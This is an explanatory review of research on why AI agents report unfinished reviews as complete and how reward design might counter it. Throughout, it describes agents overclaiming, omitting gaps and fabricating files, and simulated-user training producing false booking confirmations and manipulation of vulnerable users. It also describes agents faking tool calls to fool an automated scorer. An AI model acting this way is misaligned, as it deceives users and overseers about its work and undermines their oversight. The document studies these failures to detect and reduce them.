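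*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes training a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a "love" reaction, then using it to train a chatbot alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, love reactions rose by 28%. The paper also reports that the chatbot learned to attract reactions without giving better replies, so this reward had to be balanced carefully against the others. The results show that training on an optional reaction can change a model's behaviour considerably, but they concern how users like a chatbot's replies, not how they respond to an agent's reports of unfinished work.

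Cursor, which makes a code editor, described in 2026 how it uses real-time reinforcement learning to train its coding model, Composer. It turns users' responses to the agent into rewards and frequently releases retrained versions. It evaluates these versions by signs such as whether the agent's edits stay in the project and whether users send a dissatisfied follow-up. At one stage the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. Product signals can thus encourage an agent to leave work undone as well as to oversell it, depending on which behaviour goes unpenalised.

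The most direct evidence about false reports again comes from simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. In other settings, the models learned to manipulate susceptible users and behave well with the rest, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Such behaviour could easily go unnoticed in an average rating across all users.

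The booking result shows that rewarding approval from simulated users is enough to produce overclaims when those users approve without knowing the outcome. It doesn't show how often real users would approve of a false report, or whether the rewards companies use would have the same effect. The accounts from OpenAI, Meta and Cursor don't settle this either, because none of them compares users' reactions to truthful and false reports about the same work.

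## Whether these preferences explain how agents report

Agents often hide unfinished work, but this doesn't show that raters taught them to. An agent could pick up the habit from raters who dislike admissions, from a program that scores results without reading reports, or from training tasks that it always finished, and its reports would look much the same in each case.

### How often agents hide an unfinished review

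The best evidence on agents' own reports comes from OverclaimBench, a set of file reviews that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026. It contains five jobs: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief drawn from a software team's backlog. The researchers gave each job to each of 12 models 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers put no pressure on the agents in the prompts and asked them to say how they had scoped the review, so an agent that admitted to unfinished work would have been answering the user's question.

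A program established from the tool results which files had reached the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's reply and saved report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had disclosed the gap. In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent had left at least one file untouched, and in 80.4% of those its report was misleading. Some of the results were:

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Admissions among incomplete runs | Omissions among incomplete runs | Overclaims among incomplete runs |
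|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Among incomplete runs, the share of misleading reports was lowest for Claude Opus 5 (59.0%) and highest for GPT-5.6-luna (96.2%). The models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 mostly did not mention that its work was incomplete, while Claude Opus 5 either admitted it or claimed to have read everything.

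Few of these agents can simply have lost track of a file or two, because agents that had read under 10% of the material were about as likely to claim a full review as agents that had read almost everything. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files, wrote that it had read "the full service source", and missed all four defects the researchers had planted. Across all runs, agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, but only 1.8% of the others.

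Making agents read more solved only part of the problem. In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six models to use subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts and directs. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, but their share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. An agent that delegates may also pass on a false account from a subagent. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

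These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. The researchers used large collections with scattered defects partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. There were only five jobs, and the rates varied widely between them.

### Impossible tasks and everyday sessions

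The agents in OverclaimBench could have finished their reviews. Guo and colleagues tested what agents do when they can't succeed. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle such as a broken tool or a missing file, and had GPT-5 judge whether the final answer disclosed the problem. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent hid it:

| Obstacle | Range for the other ten models | GPT-5 |
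|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot open the file | 27.5% to 97.5% | 62.5% |
| File does not contain the answer | 55.0% to 90.0% | 75.0% |
| File won't open, but a similarly named one will | 2.5% to 90.0% | 42.5% |
| Agent has no tool for downloading the file | 30.0% to 97.5% | 72.5% |
| File does not exist online | 42.5% to 82.5% | 0.0% |

The figures in the third row count only cases in which the agent answered from the wrong file without saying so. Some agents wrote the missing document themselves. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus fabricated a file without marking it as synthetic in 70% of the tasks where the requested file did not exist. Some logs show that the agent had the information it needed for an honest report. One contained the line "Dose found: None", yet the agent gave the user a specific dose.

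How users ask for an answer accounts for part of this. Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which made it hard to say that the file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues dropped the format for three models that had often hidden failures, the share of hidden failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered it by 33 to 48 points. Whatever these models had learned in training, they could report failures much more often when the request allowed for it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates themselves are out of date.

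Severe cases are much rarer in everyday use. An analysis of about 8,600 real coding sessions, published in August 2026, found severe overselling in 1.8% of them. The figure counts only false accounts that were blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The language model that judged the sessions also had difficulty spotting omissions.

### A disputed experiment on human feedback

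To test whether raters' judgments cause false reports, researchers would have to train a model on those judgments and compare its reports before and after. No such experiment on agents' work reports is known. The closest, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used question answering and short programs.

For the questions, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to choose between two answers about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes in Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they trained a coding model of similar size and rewarded it whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward did not come from human judgments, but it imitated how people had checked programs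 in a pilot study, which was mostly by writing two or three simple tests of their own.

New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them, although it averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The results were:

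| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Two easy program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The outputs became hardly more correct. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. After the first kind of training, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time.

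These evaluators had a financial reason to find the truth, so the training exploited how little they could check in the time they had rather than any dislike of admissions, which the models never had a chance to make. For work reports, the result is relevant to raters who believe an overclaim, but is little evidence about raters who know the work is unfinished and resent being told.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute even this narrower result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that major bugs in the training setup may account for much of it. During training, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. When they reran the Chatbot Arena version, the model learned to choose the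 same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. When they gave the full passages to a newer model and to the reward model, and let the newer model reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, and they corrected only one of the three versions. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original researchers reply that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

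A reward model that receives only the message "I read all 40 files" can't check the claim, just as the reward model in the experiment couldn't check an argument without the passage. But an agent that skipped 16 files has a record of skipping them and could have opened them, while the model in the experiment usually had nothing to base an answer on. The experiment therefore shows that a model may learn to bluff when it can't do the task and the reward model can't check its answer, but not whether a model that could do the work would learn to bluff instead.

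### OpenAI's remedy and the 93.6% figure

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) says that o3, an earlier reasoning model, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained on tasks that were impossible to complete and rewarded the model for admitting failure. This explanation supports the idea that developers rewarded the appearance of success, but it doesn't establish that human raters were responsible, because "graders" can mean people or programs.

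The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and in OverclaimBench they misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, compared with 75% for the other nine models together. Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction can solve the problem, and the high rate is consistent with their view. But it doesn't show whether the change helped or hurt, because there was no version of GPT-5.6 without the change for comparison.

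The remedy also addressed a different situation. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do a task, while in OverclaimBench the model had to admit that it had not done something it could have. The 93.6% also excludes reviews the models completed. If the remedy led an agent to finish more reviews, the rate among the unfinished ones could stay the same or even rise, as it did when Smyth and colleagues required subagents. OpenAI may also have changed other parts of the training between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 in ways that offset the remedy.

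Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's training against deception worked on tasks close to those it targeted. When Guo and colleagues asked for a file that did not exist, GPT-5 never hid the problem, while every other model hid it at least 42.5% of the time. They think the training probably explains this. But GPT-5 still hid 72.5% of failures when it lacked a download tool, and 62.5% when it couldn't open a file. If the training was responsible for the first result, its effect seems to have transferred poorly to other obstacles. Confirming either point would require testing GPT-5 with and without the training.

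Developers now track false reports in their own testing. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. These measurements can show whether the problem is shrinking, but not what causes it, unless the developer also varies the training.

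### Why an agent might stop early

A misleading report requires an agent to leave work undone and then not say so. Memory limits and pressure to save money could explain why agents stop early, but they do much less to explain why agents don't report it.

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case much like the running example. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan about a user who asked Claude Code to check and fix 80 files. It reported that all 80 were done but had opened only 11. Aditya Singhal, a scientist who works on agents at Amazon, told her that human reviewers had favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough, and that developers later pushed models to be concise because long answers cost more. When developers pushed too hard, he said, models quietly did less than users had asked. On this account, reviewers' preferences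 had some influence, but models stopped early because developers overcorrected for long answers.

Anthropic's experience gives this explanation some support. After an AMD executive examined nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and called the tool lazy, Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. But a penalty for length doesn't favour an overclaim over an admission, because "I read 24 of the 40 files" is about as short as "I read all 40 files". At most, it could encourage agents to omit how much they read.

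Agents also have a limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. An agent that runs out of room may fail the task, so training could teach it to finish before that happens. But limited context can't explain most of the OverclaimBench results. The files for the security audit came to 17,381 tokens, 3.5% of the smallest context window among the commercial models. Even the mathematical proofs, by far the largest collection, took up 76% of that window. Smyth and colleagues couldn't rule out an effect of context limits on the open models.

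Some false statements may also be honest mistakes. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, the model sometimes restated the step correctly, approved the proof and reported that it had checked every line. It may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of reading the text given. This could explain why an agent misses a defect in a file it has opened, but it is a poor explanation for an agent's claim to have read 239 proofs it never opened.

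### How silence could be rewarded without a human preference

Training with an automated grader could teach an agent to hide gaps even if the grader never reads the agent's report. In OverclaimBench, runs that admitted gaps missed 76.8% of the planted defects, compared with 58.2% for runs that overclaimed. If a program scored reviews only by the number of planted defects they identified, the overclaiming runs would therefore score higher on average. Because the score reinforces the whole run, false claims of a full review could become more common even though they did not raise the score.

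This effect could be weak. Many developers compare runs on the same task, which would remove the part of the difference due to the harder proofs. An agent that can tell when its review is incomplete would also have no incentive to change its report, since the program would give the review the same score regardless of the report. Smyth and colleagues likewise say that giving one score to a whole run doesn't inherently favour overclaiming. The incentive becomes much stronger when the grader reads the report and accepts its claims, as many LLM judges do with unfinished tasks.

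Agents also sometimes try to deceive automated scorers. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Some agents expected the automated scorer to inspect their trajectories and tested ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Because this happened during an evaluation, it doesn't show how the agents acquired the tendency.

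Agents might falsely report finished work even if no grader ever rewarded a false report. Suppose an agent was trained only on reviews of ten short files, and always read all ten before saying it had finished. It would have earned the same scores whether its goal was to finish the review or to say that the review was finished, so training could have instilled either goal. An agent that had learned the second would seem honest until it was given so many files that reading them all took much more effort. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Smyth and colleagues offer it as an alternative to the view that agents learned to exploit graders who couldn't tell real completion from claimed completion.

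The two explanations call for different remedies. If graders rewarded false claims, developers need to check the claims. If the agent never met a task it was likely to leave unfinished, better checking would change nothing, because all its reports were true. Developers would have to add tasks on which agents fall short. OverclaimBench can't distinguish these explanations because it tests models after training and has no record of what was rewarded during training.

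### Greenblatt's account

Ryan Greenblatt makes a broader version of the argument about graders in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research. He had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks, often with little supervision. He found that they often stopped early, played down problems and claimed to have finished. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes from a mix of habits that scored well in training, not from a deliberate plan to deceive.

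In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but did not make the program use them. The existing tests still passed because the old code was running. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

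Greenblatt found that when he asked an agent whether it had completed all of its instructions, it usually admitted at once that it had not. The agent therefore had access to this information, at least when someone asked for it. This counts against ignorance as a general explanation for why agents don't report unfinished work, and suggests that they have learned not to volunteer it.

Greenblatt mainly blames how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. The agents tended to skip parts that were difficult and that a program couldn't easily verify. He guesses that training rewarded them for leaving out parts where a failure would have been obvious, and for not mentioning the omission. Either a person or a language model would produce this pattern by grading on appearances. When Greenblatt had other AI agents review the work, their assessments sometimes matched actual progress poorly, partly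 because runs that cheated and exaggerated looked better but accomplished less.

Greenblatt also considers limits on length and context. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, which is consistent with training that penalized long runs or risked cutting them off. Opus 4.6 had a context window five times as large and usually got further into a task before it began to cut work short, at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, still well short of the limit. He notes that such limits could explain why a model rushes to finish but would not excuse its failure to mention it.

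His evidence is one experienced user's impressions, and he says his unusual tasks probably make the problem more common and more visible. Some people had told him that overselling was less of a problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OverclaimBench later found the highest rates of misleading reports in the GPT-5.6 models, which ran in Codex. The models and tasks differed, so neither observation refutes the other, but informal comparisons between developers' agents are unreliable.

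Greenblatt is also sceptical of developers' own assessments. Anthropic's system cards led him to expect Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to be much better behaved than he found them. He attributes the difference partly to his unusual use of the models and partly to the company tuning them to its own tests, and says commercial incentives may also have contributed. He therefore gives limited weight to Anthropic's description of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far, and notes that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when told not to.

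He nevertheless expected improvement, because these faults make agents less useful to customers. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated, on tasks similar to his own and as hard for future models as his were for current ones. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge.

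OverclaimBench, published five months later, found that the newer Claude models still misled users in most of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the year runs until April 2027 and Greenblatt's tasks were more open-ended than file reviews.

### How much can be assigned to human preference

The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some support to the idea that raters reward false claims because they can't check them, though its setup is disputed. No experiment has traced an agent's misleading reports to a dislike of admissions that work is unfinished, though the small penalties for expressing doubt in question answering make that link plausible.

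A shared human preference also cannot fully explain how agents report, because models differ. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 41% of its incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6-luna in about 4%. If developers' raters have broadly similar tastes, those tastes might help explain why most reports from both models were misleading, but not a tenfold difference in admissions. Part of the difference could come from the jobs each model left incomplete. The rest probably comes from developers' choices, including the tasks they trained on, the instructions they gave raters and the evidence they gave graders.

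The evidence isn't enough to quantify how much human preference contributes. That would require knowing how much of an agent's reward came from human judgments of its reports, and how those judgments differed between candid and misleading reports of the same work. The case is stronger for a broader cause, which is that developers reward work that looks finished without reliably checking that it is. OpenAI's explanation of o3 and Greenblatt's observations both support this, and LLM judges can give such rewards as easily as people can. Developers could therefore remove every human rater from training and still produce an agent that reports unfinished work as finished.

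## Letting raters check the work behind the report

Developers can weaken the incentive to hide unfinished work by changing what judges know when they score a report. A judge could compare the report with the trajectory, wait until the user has relied on the work, run the agent's code, or learn beforehand what the agent can do. Researchers have tried the first of these on real work reports. The evidence for the others comes from shopping advice, short programs and driving videos.

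### Checking each claim against the trajectory

A checker splits the report into statements that the trajectory could support or contradict, then looks for the evidence on each one. In the running example, suppose the 24 files the agent read are those on sign-in, charges, refunds and account data. The check would go like this:

| Report | Statement | What the trajectory shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
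| Overclaim | "I read all 40 files in full" | Tools returned the contents of 24 files | False |
| Overclaim | "found three defects" | The agent identified three, all in files it read | Supported |
| Admission | "I read 24 of the 40 files" | Tools returned the contents of 24 files | Supported |
| Admission | "I did not open the 16 files in the export and notification folders" | No tool call opened them | Supported |
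| Omission | "I reviewed the payments service, covering sign-in, charges, refunds and account data" | The agent read the files on all four areas | Depends on whether "the payments service" means all of it |

The agent that overclaimed loses credit for one statement but keeps credit for the defects it reported. The report with the omission could pass, because every detail in it is true.

Yang and colleagues automated this procedure in a program called FaithDetector, which uses the language model GPT-6 Astra. It returns a verdict on each claim, with the evidence and a reason. The researchers decided what it should look for by studying 339 claims that coding agents had conceded were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing some real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The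 health check had passed for the previous version, but the new one had not yet started. A checker therefore has to confirm that the evidence concerns the same version and conditions as the claim.

The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims, meaning false or unsupported ones. The results were:

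| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims that it left alone | 97.76% | 95.83% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims with the F1 for faithful ones. The rates imply that FaithDetector caught 421 of 484 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 42 of 1,872 faithful ones. Either method would detect more than the 41% of overclaims needed to make overclaiming unprofitable in the earlier example. But these agents had not been trained against the detector, and Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against it may learn to evade it, which would lower its recall. The same team wrote the detector's instructions and labelled the claims,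 so the instructions and labels may share mistakes.

False alarms would penalize truthful agents. FaithDetector flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims, and the reports in the test averaged about six claims each. If its errors are independent, an entirely truthful report has a 13% chance of at least one false alarm with six claims and a 36% chance with 20. Suppose a developer gives any flagged report a 2, the hypothetical score for a detected overclaim. A truthful admission that would otherwise score 6 would then lose about 0.5 points on average if it contained six claims, but only 0.1 if it contained one. Agents could therefore raise their scores by reporting less, which could lead to omissions.

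The problem grows as agents become more honest. About a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful. If training reduced that to 2% and the detector's error rates stayed the same, more than half of the claims it flagged would be true. A developer could limit the damage by penalizing only the flagged claim, or by having someone confirm the alarm before any penalty.

In one false alarm in the test, an agent reported that installing a project's packages had created a certain file, as such an installation normally does. The trajectory showed that the file had not existed before and that the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. An agent trained on such verdicts might also add a needless check for every statement, much like the earlier agent that pasted in notes on all 40 files to prove it had read them.

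The method also depends on what the trajectory contains. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had conceded, then dropped 56 because the records did not establish what had happened, leaving the 339. A developer who penalized every unconfirmed claim would penalize agents for gaps in the log.

### Rating again after the outcome is known

If raters wait until someone has relied on the work, they can judge it by what happened instead of guessing. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on chatbots that give advice. In its main setting, a shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the product details. A language model played the shopper, chose one of three products or none, and judged which of two conversations had served it better. It made this judgment either before learning whether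 the product met its requirement (the immediate condition) or afterward (the hindsight condition).

The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each advice task. They scored the shopper's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and -1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the benefit was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. When one small chatbot was trained on immediate judgments, satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, but the shopper's true benefit averaged -0.71. With hindsight judgments, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and true benefit rose to 0.18. In one conversation where none of the televisions had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate judgments said that two of them did. The one trained on hindsight judgments told the shopper that none did, which was unwelcome news, much like an admission of unfinished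 work.

Two hundred people then used chatbots trained in these two ways. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
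| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The later ratings differed by more than a point. This is better evidence about human reactions than the simulated users in PersonaCUABench, but people tested only the finished chatbots, and a language model made all the judgments used in training. The participants also weren't spending their own money on products they needed.

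Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them. They argue that this works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by making a false promise. When the simulator was the small chatbot's own underlying model, the true benefit was still 0.12, down from 0.18.

For the file review, a developer could plant a defect in the notification folder and simulate what the user does after reading each report. A user who read the admission would probably search the folder and find the defect, while one who read the overclaim might release the software, and customers would stop receiving refund notices. A rater who saw both outcomes would have a reason to prefer the admission, even though the agent had done the same work each time. Nobody is known to have tried this with work reports.

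Later ratings fail when the outcome stays hidden. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information before rating again, so they could not discover that the chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N further steps, the estimated difference in value between two outputs is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max - r_min)/(1 - γ)

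Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible values of one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. If a step is a week and γ is 0.9, waiting another seven weeks roughly halves the possible error. But this assumes the rater sees what happened during those weeks. A user who never learns about the missing refund notices can't correct the rating, however long the developer waits.

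### What surviving code shows

Developers can also wait to see whether an agent's code stays in a project. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 accepted contributions by agents and people to 215 open-source projects. At any given time, maintainers were about 17% less likely to change a surviving agent-written line than a surviving human-written one (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93).

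This doesn't show that the agents' code was better. A file's size and how recently people had changed it were better predictors of whether the agents' lines would change than the code itself was. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that only 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code were corrections, similar to the 32.5% for human code. A developer who treated every changed line as a failure would therefore penalize agents mostly for changes that weren't corrections.

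The results also depend on which agent is measured and which files are counted. Within 14 days of acceptance, maintainers had modified 12.0% of the lines written by the agent Devin, compared with 9.6% of human lines. When the researchers included code copied from other projects and automatically generated code, the share of human lines that had changed rose from 30.1% to 50.3%. About a third of the human lines were in such files, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. Unlike the 44% survival rate in SWE-chat, these figures cover only changes made after maintainers accepted the code, so they omit rejected work.

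Judging agents by how long their code survives could even count against an honest one. A maintainer who is told that a function is unfinished knows to rewrite it, but may leave the same code untouched for months if the agent claims that it works. The false report would score better until somebody found the fault. These studies did not examine what agents had said about their code.

### Running the code before voting

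Raters can see some of the outcome of software work immediately by running the program. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site where a user asks for a program, two unnamed models each write one, and the site runs both. It waits until both have finished so that speed doesn't influence the vote. The user can then click through the programs, enter data and edit the code before voting. In one comparison, both models' code for an image gallery looked reasonable when read, but only one produced a good gallery when run.

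Votes on code that nobody has run can be a poor guide to whether it works. In Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between suggested snippets, model rankings correlate weakly or negatively with scores on functional tests, according to *SWE-IF* (2025). The programmers' choices weren't necessarily mistaken, since they may reasonably care about other qualities, such as readability.

Whether running the code changed people's choices is less clear. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code had run, but their main analysis doesn't compare the same voters' choices with and without running it. They tested LLM judges that way instead, measuring how often each judge predicted the human vote:

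| Judge | Code only | Code and the result of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges did better with the results. The gains were generally largest for diagrams and games, where much of the quality is visible, and smaller for problem solving. This suggests that voters based their choices partly on what they saw when the programs ran, but the evidence is indirect, and even the best judge disagreed with a third of the votes.

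Running a program also tests only what the rater thinks to try. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run programs on their own tests, but still made more mistakes after the model had trained on easy tests. In Greenblatt's example, the program never used the agent's new functions, so it would have run normally. A rater might catch such gaps by trying the exact feature the agent claims to have finished, but that takes longer than opening the program and looking around.

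For the file review, a rater could at most reproduce the three defects, which would reveal nothing about the 16 unread files.

### What raters think the agent could have done

Raters judge an agent partly by what they think it is able to do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who trusts the car's steering may prefer the short road, while one who doesn't will prefer the detour. In their model, a rater scores each action by its advantage:

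advantage = value of the action - value the rater expects from the agent at that point

The rater's belief about the agent's ability determines both values, because it affects how well they think the agent will carry on afterwards.

To test whether such beliefs matter, the researchers showed people pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both obeyed the law. Before seeing the pairs, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 46 participants per group.

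Participants who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The difference was small. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The experiment shows that a short video can shift preferences, but it didn't involve unfinished work.

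The same reasoning suggests why a rater who thinks a task was easy would give a lower mark to a report that admits the work is unfinished. Suppose the rater believes the agent could easily have read all 40 files, and so expects work worth 10 points. A review of 24 files, worth 6 points, falls 4 short. A rater who expected only 5 points would be pleased by the same report. The first rater will probably give it a lower mark out of five than the second.

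In a matched pair, this expectation cancels out because it applies equally to both reports. But the rater's belief about the task's difficulty still affects whether they trust the overclaim. If the task seems easy, the rater might give "I read all 40 files" a 90% chance of being true, and the claim would rate 3.6 points higher than the admission under the earlier scoring. If the task seems hard and the rater gives the claim a 30% chance, it would rate only 1.2 points higher. In this example, believing the task was easy triples the reward for overclaiming, even if the rater doesn't resent the admission at all.

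Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or periodically showing them examples of its current behaviour during training. For file reviews, a developer could tell raters how often the agent finishes reviewing collections of a similar size. This information has to be accurate. The commercial agents in OverclaimBench had room to read every file, so telling raters that they could not complete such reviews would excuse agents for stopping early. Raters who hear that agents often leave reviews unfinished may also distrust agents that truthfully report a complete review.

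Raters with accurate beliefs about an agent don't always train it better. In the researchers' simulated grid with cliffs, an agent that moved at random half the time did better when the artificial rater knew this than when the rater assumed the agent had perfect control (an average return of -7.36 against -8.45). But when the agent moved at random only a tenth of the time, it did better if the rater wrongly assumed perfect control (3.11 against 1.47).

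### What each check costs and where it works

These studies say little about cost, so the comparison below rests mainly on what each procedure requires:

| Change | Added cost per rating | Work it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against the trajectory | A model's reading of the whole record, plus a person's time on disputed claims | Any task with a complete record | Misses omissions and claims the record can't settle |
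| Rating again after real use | Little labour, but weeks or months of delay | Work whose faults become obvious in use | Misses faults nobody discovers |
| Rating after a simulated outcome | Extra model runs, plus the preparation of test cases | Tasks where the developer knows the right result | Rewards the wrong behaviour if the simulated user is unrealistic |
| Running the output first | Computing and several minutes of a rater's time | Programs, web pages and charts | Misses conditions the rater doesn't try |
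| Telling raters what the agent can do | Close to nothing once the briefing exists | Any task | Misleads raters if the briefing is wrong or out of date |

Sun and colleagues spent about $100 on automated judging of about 1,000 computer tasks, or roughly 10 cents per task. A claim-by-claim check could cost a similar amount because it also requires a model to read the trajectory, though long trajectories would raise the cost. A human rater who earned an assumed wage of $30 an hour and spent ten minutes on each comparison would cost $5 per comparison, about 50 times as much as the automated judging.

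A more expensive rating can save money if it makes the better output easier to recognize. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) measures the strength of a preference by its margin, the winner's share of the votes minus 50%. By the usual statistical formula, an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55–45 preference from an even split takes about 800 votes, while a 60–40 preference takes about 200. If running the code widened the margin from 5 points to 10, the developer would save money as long as each vote cost less than four times as much. The paper also notes that running code doesn't fully capture qualities such as readability and ease of maintenance, so voters would still disagree to some extent.

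Developers also don't need to check every report thoroughly. In the earlier example with a heavy penalty for detected overclaims, overclaiming no longer benefited the agent once raters caught about 17% of overclaims. A developer could therefore pay experts to examine a random fifth of reports, as long as they caught nearly every overclaim they examined and rarely accused an honest agent.

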